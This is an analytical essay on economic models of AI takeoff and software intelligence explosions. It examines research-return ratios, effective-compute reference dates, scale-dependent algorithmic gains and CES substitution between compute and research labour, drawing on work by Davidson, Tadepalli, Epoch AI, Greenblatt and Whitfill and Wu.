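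Their estimate of the speed of an explosion has a separate weakness in its value of λ. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and with a first doubling time of 4.5 months, these values make software progress ten times faster within about 17 months. But λ = 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas duplicated work among researchers would make it less than double. If λ is 1 and β is lowered to keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

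### Two ratios instead of one

Tadepalli rejects the idea of a single measure because, if one number describes all research ability, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace any strong one. For example, the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

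His model therefore tracks two measures: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, its output per unit of compute on those tasks. As A rises, efficiency grows as A^η, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as A^(−μ). Research needs all the tasks, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how far it can, from 0 (not at all) to 1.

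An explosion then requires two ratios to be above 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

The smaller of the two improvements, in capability or in efficiency, determines what happens in the long run. If capability improves too slowly, AI becomes extremely productive at its own tasks, but the remaining human tasks limit research. If efficiency improves too slowly, a nearly fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Total research can never exceed human labour plus AI labour, so progress eventually slows even as AI learns to do almost everything.

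Both ratios are invariant under powers, because switching to A^p divides η, μ and β by p. The model also accounts for the upper limit on capability, since AI can't do more than 100% of tasks. The maximum possible amount of research depends on the share of tasks left to humans. With Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, halving that share raises the maximum by a factor of 5.9, whether the share falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, even though the second change adds only one percentage point to the share of tasks automated.

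For the efficiency returns, Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 per year by growth in research staff of 0.86 per year. For the capability returns, he uses the growth of the time horizon and the distribution of task lengths to infer how fast the human share is shrinking.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
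| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The model would predict an explosion in 56% of simulations if it used only efficiency and in 85% if it used only capability, compared with 49% when it requires both. In another 37%, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges he chose to span the published evidence.

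In Tadepalli's model, the two measures can't be combined into one number, because progress in capability can't make up for slow progress in efficiency. Combining them anyway would make the verdict look even stronger. Multiplying Tadepalli's efficiency returns by Forethought's factor of 2 for capability gains gives 2.14, well above the threshold.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a gain in efficiency. Forethought counts doing a familiar task better as a gain in capability, but Tadepalli counts it as a gain in efficiency because he assumes that better work is interchangeable with cheaper work. His data may miss some of these gains because they track the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, such as a given score on a science test, and show little about improvements beyond that level. If such improvements are large, 1.07 is too low and some of Forethought's adjustment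 belongs in the efficiency returns.

The choice matters a great deal even among measures of efficiency. Tadepalli's 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. He gives half the weight to the cost of running AI, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and a sixth to each of the others. Dividing each estimate by the same growth in research staff gives the result he would have found using that estimate alone.

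| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running AI at a fixed score on a science test | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed standard | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Three of the four predict an explosion, and the last is far below the threshold. One of the three, 1.07, is too close to 1 to mean much. This spread helps explain why efficiency growth is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's results. When the simulations are ranked by efficiency growth, an explosion occurs in none of the bottom fifth and 85% of the top fifth.

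The capability returns stay above 1 under larger errors. They fall from 3.45 to 1.35 if σ is set to 0, which means that extra work on one task can't make up at all for a shortfall on another. They fall to 1.37 if σ stays at 0.61 and each doubling of the time horizon automates the smallest share of remaining work that Tadepalli considers. Only both changes together bring them below 1, to 0.53.

### The taste-only singularity

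The AI Futures Model includes explosions that come from AI with better research judgement than any human, which Tadepalli leaves out. In the model, research effort is research taste multiplied by the rate at which a company can run experiments, and the growth rate of software is proportional to research effort × S^(−β), where S is the software level. Its developers define m as the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and say that a "taste-only singularity" occurs if m exceeds β.

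The condition m > β is the same threshold as λη/β > 1 in different notation. With compute and the rate of experiments fixed, research effort is proportional to S^m, so the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m−β). This is the research equation with λ = 1 and η = m. Replacing S with a power of S divides m and β by the same number, so it doesn't change whether m > β.

The value of m comes from a logarithmic scale. The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by 1.53, which is 0.61 doublings. The model assumes that AI gains a fixed number of these standard deviations each time effective compute doubles, so m is 0.61 times that number. If the best researchers had only twice the taste of the median, m would be about half as large.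 The assumed gap in taste is a claim about people, and no change of scale can remove it. The model also extrapolates far beyond the human range. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median's taste, and there are no humans at that level to compare it with.

With the parameter values of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, the condition holds in 38% of simulations. Progress can be fast even when the condition fails. The median simulation takes five years to go from automated coding to superintelligence.

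### Several sectors at once

A single ratio isn't enough when there is more than one research sector. Davidson and colleagues derive a condition for an economy with several sectors in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper (number 35155). Growth becomes explosive if the technological feedback between sectors and the economic feedback through higher output together outweigh the diminishing returns to new ideas. This can still happen when there are tasks AI can't yet do, if automation advances fast enough. That requirement resembles Tadepalli's condition on capability.

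A simplified version with two sectors, software and hardware, shows how such a condition responds to a change of measure. The algebra and the numbers here are illustrative and don't come from the working paper. Let r_S and r_H be each sector's returns from its own progress, both below 1, so that neither can explode alone. Let a be the strength of the effect of hardware on software research, divided by the β of software, and let b be the strength of the effect of software on hardware research, divided by the β of hardware. Together the two sectors explode if

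a × b > (1 − r_S) × (1 − r_H)

With r_S = 0.6, r_H = 0.5, a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, the left-hand side is 0.24 and the right-hand side is 0.20, so the model predicts an explosion. Measuring software by its square leaves r_S and r_H unchanged but doubles a to 0.6 and halves b to 0.4. The product ab is still 0.24, so the prediction does not change.

The separate values of a and b depend on how software progress is measured. On the first measure, software seems to help hardware more than hardware helps software, and on the second the reverse seems true. Only the product around the whole loop is independent of the scale, because each quantity's scale enters once where the quantity has an effect and once where something affects it, and the two cancel. The same is true of longer loops, including those that pass through economic output.

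They cancel only if the modeller uses the same measure in both places. If a comes from a study that measures software by A, and b from one that measures it by A², the modeller would multiply 0.3 by 0.4, get 0.12, which is below 0.20, and wrongly predict a fizzle. A units check would not catch this error, because a and b are both pure numbers. This is a practical risk for models with many sectors, since they need many such numbers and a modeller is unlikely to find them all in one study.

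## Effective compute and its reference date

The Full Takeoff Model, *GATE* and the AI Futures Model all track AI progress in effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the software level. The unit is one operation run with the algorithms of a chosen reference date. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy uses 2020, and gives the example that one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. In that example, a training run of 10^26 operations in 2025 would count as 10^27. *GATE* typically sets the software level to 1 at the start of a simulation, which makes the starting date the reference date.

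Multiplying a training run's compute by a software factor makes sense only if the factor is the same for every task and every size of run. If one operation with 2025 software were as useful as ten with 2020 software for writing code, but only two for drafting contracts, no single number of 2020 operations would describe a 2025 system. If the factor were ten in a small run and a thousand in a large one, it would depend on the compute it multiplies.

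When the condition holds, the reference date matters as little as the base year in a table of inflation-adjusted prices. Moving it from 2020 to 2025 divides every level by ten. Davidson's best guess for the compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks falls from 10^36 to 10^35, and his figure for 20% of tasks falls from 10^32 to 10^31. Their ratio is still 10,000, and effective compute that triples in a year does so on either scale. The reference date causes an error only when someone compares a requirement in 2020 operations with a supply in 2025 operations. The comparison is then off by a factor of ten, or about two years at the average speed Davidson assumes.

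### From a gap to a number of years

The gap of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), is a guess from weak evidence, and Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. In people, a 10% larger brain goes with roughly five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as large might add 120. An AI model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute, which suggests a gap of about two orders of magnitude.

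Effective compute in the largest training run equals the software level times operations per dollar times dollars spent, so the growth rates of the three add. Ignoring any help from AI, Davidson expects effective compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once companies can no longer increase the share of the world's chips used in a single run. At an average of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to close. The units balance because orders of magnitude are pure numbers, so dividing them by a rate per year gives years.

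The full model includes bottlenecks left out of this sum, which lengthen the eight years to 12, and help from AI, which shortens them to five. The median of about three years comes from simulations that vary all the inputs. It is lower partly because the simulations use smaller gaps, with a median of 3.3. Takeoff time also isn't proportional to the gap. A gap of two would take two to three years instead of four, because companies could cross about half of it just by putting more of their chips into one run.

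Davidson expects software to improve by 31% a year once investors recognise AI's potential. That is 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, about a third of the total of 0.4. Growth in physical compute accounts for the rest, at least until AI begins to speed up research.

Predicted calendar dates depend on the levels of effective compute as well as the gap between them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the Full Takeoff Model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040 with Davidson's settings. With newer data on compute and algorithms, which have both advanced faster than Davidson expected, the Full Takeoff Model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

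### From effective compute to automated tasks

*GATE* converts effective compute into a share of tasks with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Its formula simplifies to

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(T/C)/Δ)

Here f is the share of tasks AI can do, f₀ is the share at the start, C is effective compute, T is the amount needed for full automation and Δ is the gap in orders of magnitude. The line applies while C is between T/10^Δ and T; f is f₀ below that range and 1 above it. C includes a bonus for letting a trained system compute for longer on each problem. In one of *GATE*'s examples, using up to 100 times more computation per problem has the same effect as ten times more training.

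For example, if f₀ = 5% and Δ = 4, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates about another 24% of tasks, and AI can do just over half of all tasks when C is a hundredth of T. Only the ratio T/C appears in the formula, so changing the reference date doesn't affect the result as long as the modeller converts both T and C.

The gap is easier to get wrong. *GATE* takes this gap from Davidson, but his starts when 20% of tasks are automated, while *GATE*'s starts where automation first rises above f₀. A user who copies Davidson's 4 orders of magnitude into the example above gets only 3.4 between 20% and 100% automation. Matching his assumption requires a Δ of 4.75.

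Restarting a simulation at a later date can also inflate software growth. *GATE* slows this growth as the software level S approaches a maximum, S_max, by multiplying the growth rate by log(S_max/S) / log(S_max/S₀), where S₀ is the level at the start. Suppose software can improve 10,000-fold in total. After the first 100-fold improvement, this factor is one half. If a user restarts the simulation there, the factor returns to 1, which alone doubles the growth rate. Refitting the model's constants to the growth observed on the new date corrects this.

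### Do algorithmic gains depend on scale?

The best-known estimate of the software multiplier for language models assumes that the multiplier doesn't vary with the size of the training run. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists two other estimates, 6 and 7½ months. The agreement among the three doesn't test the assumption, since each estimate is a single rate for training runs of every size.

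Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the individual improvements behind such figures. They trained small language models with and without particular changes and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, including the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Published estimates for changes they didn't test, such as better data, bring the total to about 76. The work by Ho and colleagues implies a factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

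Most of the missing progress depends on scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to about 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017. The advantage grows because the avoidable part of the error falls as compute^(−0.093) for a modern Transformer but only as compute^(−0.067) for an LSTM. These exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4, so a constant multiplier cannot represent it.

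Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets of about 10^22 operations, the improvements give a combined factor of 3,360. This includes a factor of 352 from the move to Transformers, multiplied by 3.7 from a better balance between model size and training data. At 10^16 operations, the combined factor could be as low as 20.

Gundlach and colleagues compare their estimate of 2.1-fold a year with 2.8-fold for the earlier one, but the 2.8 figure is too high. Growth of 2.8-fold a year for 11 years would give a gain of over 80,000-fold, not 22,000-fold. A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

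The 3,360 figure is rough. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860. A conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total at 6,930. Few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning could also narrow the difference. The evidence that the advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of its size at the frontier.

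A thought experiment in the same paper shows that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. A company trains the same type of Transformer every year with more and more compute, and invents nothing new. Its algorithms improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but by 0% when measured against a simpler Transformer.

Most other work also suggests that gains from algorithms depend on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab, found that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that Gundlach and colleagues may understate the effect. They assume a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network at a time. Two other papers estimate gains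 of 7-fold and 20-fold for large runs, rising with compute. Filtering the training data is an exception, since it seems to help small runs but stop helping, or even hurt, in very large ones. Forethought thinks dependence on scale is likely for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but finds no conclusive evidence.

The condition about tasks has received less attention. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 44-fold gain in image recognition between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. This is well below the figures for language, so a single multiplier for all cognitive tasks is at best an average.

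### Two gaps for one system

This invented example shows how a varying multiplier affects takeoff time. With 2026 algorithms, AI needs 10^26 operations to do 20% of tasks and 10^30 to do all of them. These algorithms are ten times as good as those of 2020 in the smaller run and 1,000 times as good in the larger one, so the requirements in 2020 operations are 10^27 and 10^33.

| Reference algorithms | 20% of tasks | All tasks | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Takeoff at 0.5 per year |
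|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 10^30 | 4 | 8 years |
| 2020 | 10^27 | 10^33 | 6 | 12 years |

Suppose algorithms stop improving and physical compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. Closing the gap of six orders of magnitude in 2020 operations then takes eight years, because each tenfold increase in physical compute moves the system 1.5 orders of magnitude along the 2020 scale. Its speed on that scale is therefore 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, and 6/0.75 is eight. The answer of 12 years comes from dividing the same gap by 0.5, which is the growth rate in physical operations. The Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* have no way to make this correction because they count every tenfold increase in physical compute as exactly a tenfold increase in effective compute.

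The exponents in Gundlach and colleagues allow the same calculation for real algorithms. The next table converts a gap of four orders of magnitude for a modern Transformer to three older references. The paper does not include these conversions, which extrapolate its formulas far beyond the range of any experiment.

| Reference | Gap | Takeoff at an uncorrected 0.5 per year |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 4 | 8 years |
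| Transformer with its original components | 4.2 | 8.4 years |
| LSTM | 5.6 | 11 years |
| Transformer scaled up by the advice of 2020 | 8.1 | 16 years |

The last row matters most for Davidson, whose reference date is 2020. The standard advice that year was to spend most extra compute on larger models. In 2022 researchers showed that training data should grow as fast as model size. Following the old advice takes more compute for the same result, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of compute in very large runs. If "2020 algorithms" meant following that advice exactly, Davidson's gap of four would shrink to about two under the 2022 approach.

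His definition avoids this problem because it assumes that experts from 2020 get two to five years to experiment with the larger amount of compute before they design the training run. They would probably notice the problem in that time. Readers who use his 10^36 figure should also adopt this assumption.

### What survives

Epoch AI defends the single index in *GATE* on the practical ground that few other factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for software, but it acknowledges that the index misses how improvements vary with scale. The second table supports this defence over a limited range. Between a Transformer with its original components and a modern one, the multiplier changes by a factor of only 1.5 over four orders of magnitude, which is negligible next to Davidson's range of one to eight for the gap. The approximation is much safer when the reference algorithm is recent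 and scaled up sensibly. With an old algorithm it can fail altogether, because if the algorithm's performance levels off below what the task requires, no amount of effective compute is enough.

Some conclusions don't need a constant multiplier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, and finds that its results would be the same if better algorithms changed the exponent. Forecasts in which physical compute keeps growing at its past rate are also fairly safe. The measured rate of software progress already includes any contribution from compute growth, so extrapolating both together counts that contribution correctly if the requirement uses the same reference.

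Forecasts that hold compute fixed, which include every estimate of a software intelligence explosion, are in a weaker position. Cunningham and colleagues list rates of algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Expressed as logarithmic growth rates, the first is 44% of the second. If an estimate of r = 1.2 used the frontier rate but the small-scale rate were correct, r would fall to 0.53.

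As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. With T fixed, better algorithms raise A, but capability eventually levels off at T². The formula compares A, a pure number, with T, a number of operations, so the T inside the minimum must be divided by a reference amount of compute, T\*, which makes the ceiling T²/T\*. A ceiling exists for any T\*, but how soon progress reaches it depends on T\*, which the formula omits.

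However, the small-scale rate may be the wrong one to use, because an explosion would take place at the largest scale available. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply that the gain at a fixed 10^22 operations between 2012 and 2023 was 3,360-fold, the same as at the frontier, but that 72% of it (on a logarithmic scale) came in one jump, with the Transformer in 2017. A smooth research equation describes such a record poorly, and a single jump is little evidence about when the next will come.

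Growing compute may also have led researchers to find algorithms that favour large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI working with fixed compute might look for different algorithms, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Forethought thinks that scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely, since algorithms that are useless at 10^27 operations might work in a future run of 10^32.

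The same problem affects Forethought's estimate of how far an intelligence explosion could go. Forethought estimates that once AI has automated AI research, efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. It equates this with 6 to 16 years of progress because effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year. But much of that growth came from larger training runs. If a tenfold increase in physical compute has been worth more than a tenfold gain in efficiency at fixed scale, those efficiency gains amount to fewer years of progress.

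## Combining labour and compute

The research equation treats research effort, R, as a single quantity, but AI research needs both labour to think of experiments and compute to run them. In a software intelligence explosion, labour multiplies while compute stays the same, so the outcome depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Economists usually describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

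R/R₀ = [s (C/C₀)^ρ + (1 − s) (L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is the compute available for research, L is labour, and R is the resulting research effort. C₀, L₀ and R₀ are their values at a baseline, usually today. Compute's share at the baseline is s, meaning that 1% more compute raises research effort by s%. Labour's share is 1 − s.

The substitution parameter, ρ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ = 1, a laboratory could replace all its chips with people at a fixed rate. As ρ approaches minus infinity, the inputs become useful only in fixed proportions. Economists often give the elasticity of substitution, σ, instead, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

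At ρ = 0 the exponent 1/ρ divides by zero, but as ρ approaches zero, the formula approaches

R/R₀ = (C/C₀)^s (L/L₀)^(1−s)

A constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function combines compute and labour using a parameter, ρ, that sets how easily one can replace the other. Compute and labour are substitutes if ρ is above zero and complements if it is below. As ρ approaches zero, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, which Greenblatt used with exponents of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour.

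### A share that depends on the units

Many economists write the CES function without the baseline values, using C and L directly and a parameter a in place of s. This parameter looks like a share but isn't one, because its value depends on the units of C and L, so nobody can estimate it without first stating those units. Cantore and Levine (2011), in *Getting Normalization Right*, call it a "dimensional constant", like the constant in Newton's law of gravitation, whose value depends on whether distances are in metres or miles.

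In an invented example, a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips, compute's share is 0.5 and ρ is −0.4. The value of a for this company depends on the unit used for compute. It is 0.86 if the company counts individual chips, 0.28 if it counts chips in thousands, and 0.9999998 if it measures compute in operations per second, at 10^15 per chip.

In a CES function, changing the unit of labour or compute changes the weight of one term relative to the other. In a Cobb-Douglas function, it only multiplies the whole result by a constant, which the modeller can absorb into the units of output.

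Dividing each input by its baseline value solves the problem, as it did in the research equation. Economists call this normalisation, and *The normalized CES production function* (Klump, McAdam and Willman, 2012) defines it as fixing baseline values for the relevant variables. Cantore and Levine give an equivalent remedy that keeps the original formula but calculates *a* from the share and the baseline values. They also note that De Jong's criticism covered two of the founding papers on CES functions.

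### The ceiling on the speed-up

Suppose compute stays at its baseline and labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, (L/L₀)^ρ shrinks to zero and only the compute term remains, so research effort can never exceed

s^(1/ρ) times its baseline value

With s = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. For unlimited compute and fixed labour, the ceiling is (1 − s)^(1/ρ).

A modeller who mistook *a* for compute's share, *s*, would get a ceiling of 1.4 when counting the invented company's chips one by one and 23 when counting them in thousands. Varying *ρ* while holding *a* fixed is just as misleading. Raising *ρ* from −0.4 to −0.2 makes compute less of a bottleneck, and the ceiling rises from 5.7 to 32 if *s* is held at 0.5. But if *a* is held at 0.86 instead, compute's share rises to 0.72 and the ceiling falls slightly, to 5.3.

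Davidson used the formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to reconstruct an objection from Epoch AI. Epoch's researchers had cited an elasticity of 0.7 from US manufacturing, or ρ of about −0.4, and concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson set compute's share to one half and treated the ceiling as a limit on the speed of software progress, which amounts to setting λ = 1. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make progress only about six times faster. Rounding ρ raises this ceiling, since an elasticity of exactly 0.7 gives ρ = −0.43 and a ceiling of 5.0.

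Davidson doubts that an estimate from factories applies to AI research. The data behind such estimates usually cover a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, but an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The data also show the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies redesign their production around whichever input is plentiful, and fast AI researchers might do that in days or weeks. He also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, given how much abundant labour could do to design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failures early. If the share is one half, that rules out values of ρ below −0.3. He settles on a range from −0.2 to 0.

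He relies heavily on his last argument, which derives ρ from a judgement about the ceiling instead of deriving the ceiling from ρ. The next table, which is not from Forethought, gives the speed-up from extra labour with compute fixed and s = 0.5.

| Labour multiplied by | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
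| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| No limit | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

Davidson concludes that the choice between −0.2 and 0 matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That threshold is generous, because the results already differ by a factor of three when labour has grown by three orders of magnitude.

### Where the acceleration stops

Progress stops accelerating well before research effort reaches its ceiling, because software improvements also get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for an explosion when AI can replace human researchers and hardware is fixed. In the notation used here, with η = 1, they are:

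- If ρ is above zero, λ/β must exceed 1.
- If ρ is zero, (1 − s)λ/β must exceed 1.
- If ρ is below zero, β must be negative.

A negative β means each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Software would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. So under their conditions, any negative ρ practically rules out an explosion.

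However, these conditions describe the very long run. A calculation of how long the acceleration lasts gives a less abrupt answer. At any moment, a 1% rise in A raises research effort by labour's current share. That share falls as labour becomes plentiful, and the growth rate of software peaks when λ times labour's share equals β. Let r₀ be the returns when AI takes over, already reduced for fixed compute, so that r₀ = (1 − s)λ/β. If the two shares are equal at that point, the acceleration ends once software has improved by a factor of

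(2r₀ − 1)^(−1/ρ)

| Returns at takeover (r₀) | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 29 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 243 | 59,049 |

Davidson couldn't tell where Epoch's estimate of "less than an order of magnitude" came from. It may come from a calculation of this kind, since at ρ = −0.4 the acceleration ends before a tenfold improvement unless r₀ is above about 1.75.

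The table gives less support to Davidson's view that compute may not slow an explosion until its late stages. With r₀ = 1.5, ρ = −0.2 and λ = 1, the growth rate of software peaks at only 1.33 times its starting value, although research effort could in principle rise 32-fold. Compute is an early bottleneck in this case. The acceleration lasts through several orders of magnitude only if returns are high or ρ is very close to zero. Davidson tentatively gave a 10–40% probability that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

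At ρ = −0.01 and r₀ = 1.5, the acceleration would last until software had improved by 30 orders of magnitude, far beyond the 16 at the top of Forethought's range for what is possible. A slightly negative ρ therefore makes no practical difference, although the sign of ρ determines the outcome in the infinite limit.

### Bob and the abacus

In an online exchange with Davidson, Greenblatt objected that the same formula could be used to argue that today's AI companies can't exist. He imagined a world with today's compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as capable as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. People in Bob's world could cite ρ = −0.4 and argue that even billions of superintelligences would speed up progress only about fourfold. (With equal shares, the formula gives 5.7.) But today's companies are obviously far more than four times as fast as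 Bob. Greenblatt also imagined today's researchers with a man with an abacus as their only computer. The same argument would imply that modern chips could speed them up only about fourfold.

Davidson replied that the argument applies only where neither input is already a hard bottleneck. He had chosen equal shares because both inputs seem scarce today. AI companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and researchers keep asking for more compute. In Bob's world, nobody would pay for more chips because Bob can't use the ones he has.

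Neither of them worked through the example, but doing so shows that Davidson is right about the formula. If Bob's world has a thousandth of today's labour and ρ = −0.4, the labour term grows from 0.5 to 7.9 while the compute term stays at 0.5, so compute's share drops to 0.06.

| | Bob's world | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.001 | 1 |
| Compute's share | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Research effort | 0.0049 | 1 |
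| Ceiling as a multiple of that world's own research effort | 1,165 | 5.7 |
| Ceiling as a multiple of today's research effort | 5.7 | 5.7 |

An economist in Bob's world who measured the share correctly would predict a maximum speed-up of about 1,165. Moving from Bob to today's workforce accounts for a factor of 206, and unlimited labour accounts for the remaining factor of 5.7. The ceiling is the same in both worlds, so the formula holds under a change of baseline as long as the share changes too. Bob would go wrong if he kept the share of 0.5 from a world with a thousand times as much labour.

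Greenblatt's argument from history is harder to answer. He estimated that compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, while labour has grown by three or four. If the shares are equal today, ρ is −0.4 and labour has grown by three orders of magnitude, then compute's share in 2012 was 0.99, and an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have sped up progress by only 2.5%. Even at ρ = −0.2, they would have sped it up by only 61%. If the shares were equal in 2012 instead, adding compute now would barely speed up progress. Greenblatt thought it would be an astonishing coincidence for both inputs to matter just now. He added that if ρ were low, companies would spend a falling share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, and they don't.

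Davidson found this argument "pretty compelling" against the simple version of the formula, and said it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. But he defended a version that replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, each using, say, 1% of the compute of the largest training run. Training runs have grown about as fast as companies' total compute, or faster, so the number of such experiments a company can run has changed little or fallen. Davidson guessed that effective labour had grown only about tenfold in a decade, after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality. If labour and experiments start with equal shares and ρ = −0.4, a tenfold rise in labour cuts labour's share to 0.28, so researchers remain useful.

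Greenblatt then imagined a company with OpenAI's resources but staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher only matches OpenAI's median. He guessed that it would be about ten times slower than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose staff all thought ten times faster and matched OpenAI's best researcher should be about ten times faster, unless returns run out at exactly the human level. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not devastating. However, the formula gives an asymmetric result even without returns stopping at any one point. With ρ = −0.4 and equal shares, a tenth of the labour makes research 4.1 times slower, while ten times the labour makes it 2.4 times faster.

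Greenblatt accepted that a different formula, in which compute can be a bottleneck but labour can't, could support a low ceiling. He found this somewhat plausible but remained sceptical of a ceiling as low as tenfold.

### Two answers from one dataset

Another participant pointed out a gap in the argument from history. Compute has grown much faster than labour, but it has also become much cheaper relative to wages, so the growth in quantities says little about substitution unless we compare it with the change in prices. Whitfill and Wu make that comparison. If companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and labour, then

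ln(compute / labour) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

and the slope of the line is the elasticity of substitution. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, compute prices from GPU rental rates, and wages from financial statements where these existed and from job adverts and salary websites elsewhere.

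With raw compute as the input, σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). This corresponds to ρ = 0.61, so compute and labour are strong substitutes and there is no ceiling. With near-frontier experiments as the input, σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in economic theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, labour and experiments work only in fixed proportions, so the ceiling is 1 and extra labour alone adds nothing.

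The same history supports both results in the following invented example. Suppose that the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, a company's headcount stays the same, and both its research compute and its largest training run grow 380-fold. A 380-fold change in the quantity of compute for a tenfold change in its price gives σ = 2.58. But an experiment of near-frontier size now needs 380 times as much compute, so it costs 38 times as much relative to wages. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher despite the 38-fold change in price, so σ is zero.

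For their experiment-based estimate, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so much of the model's close fit (an R² of 0.98) follows from arithmetic alone. The coefficient then measures only how headcount varies with prices.

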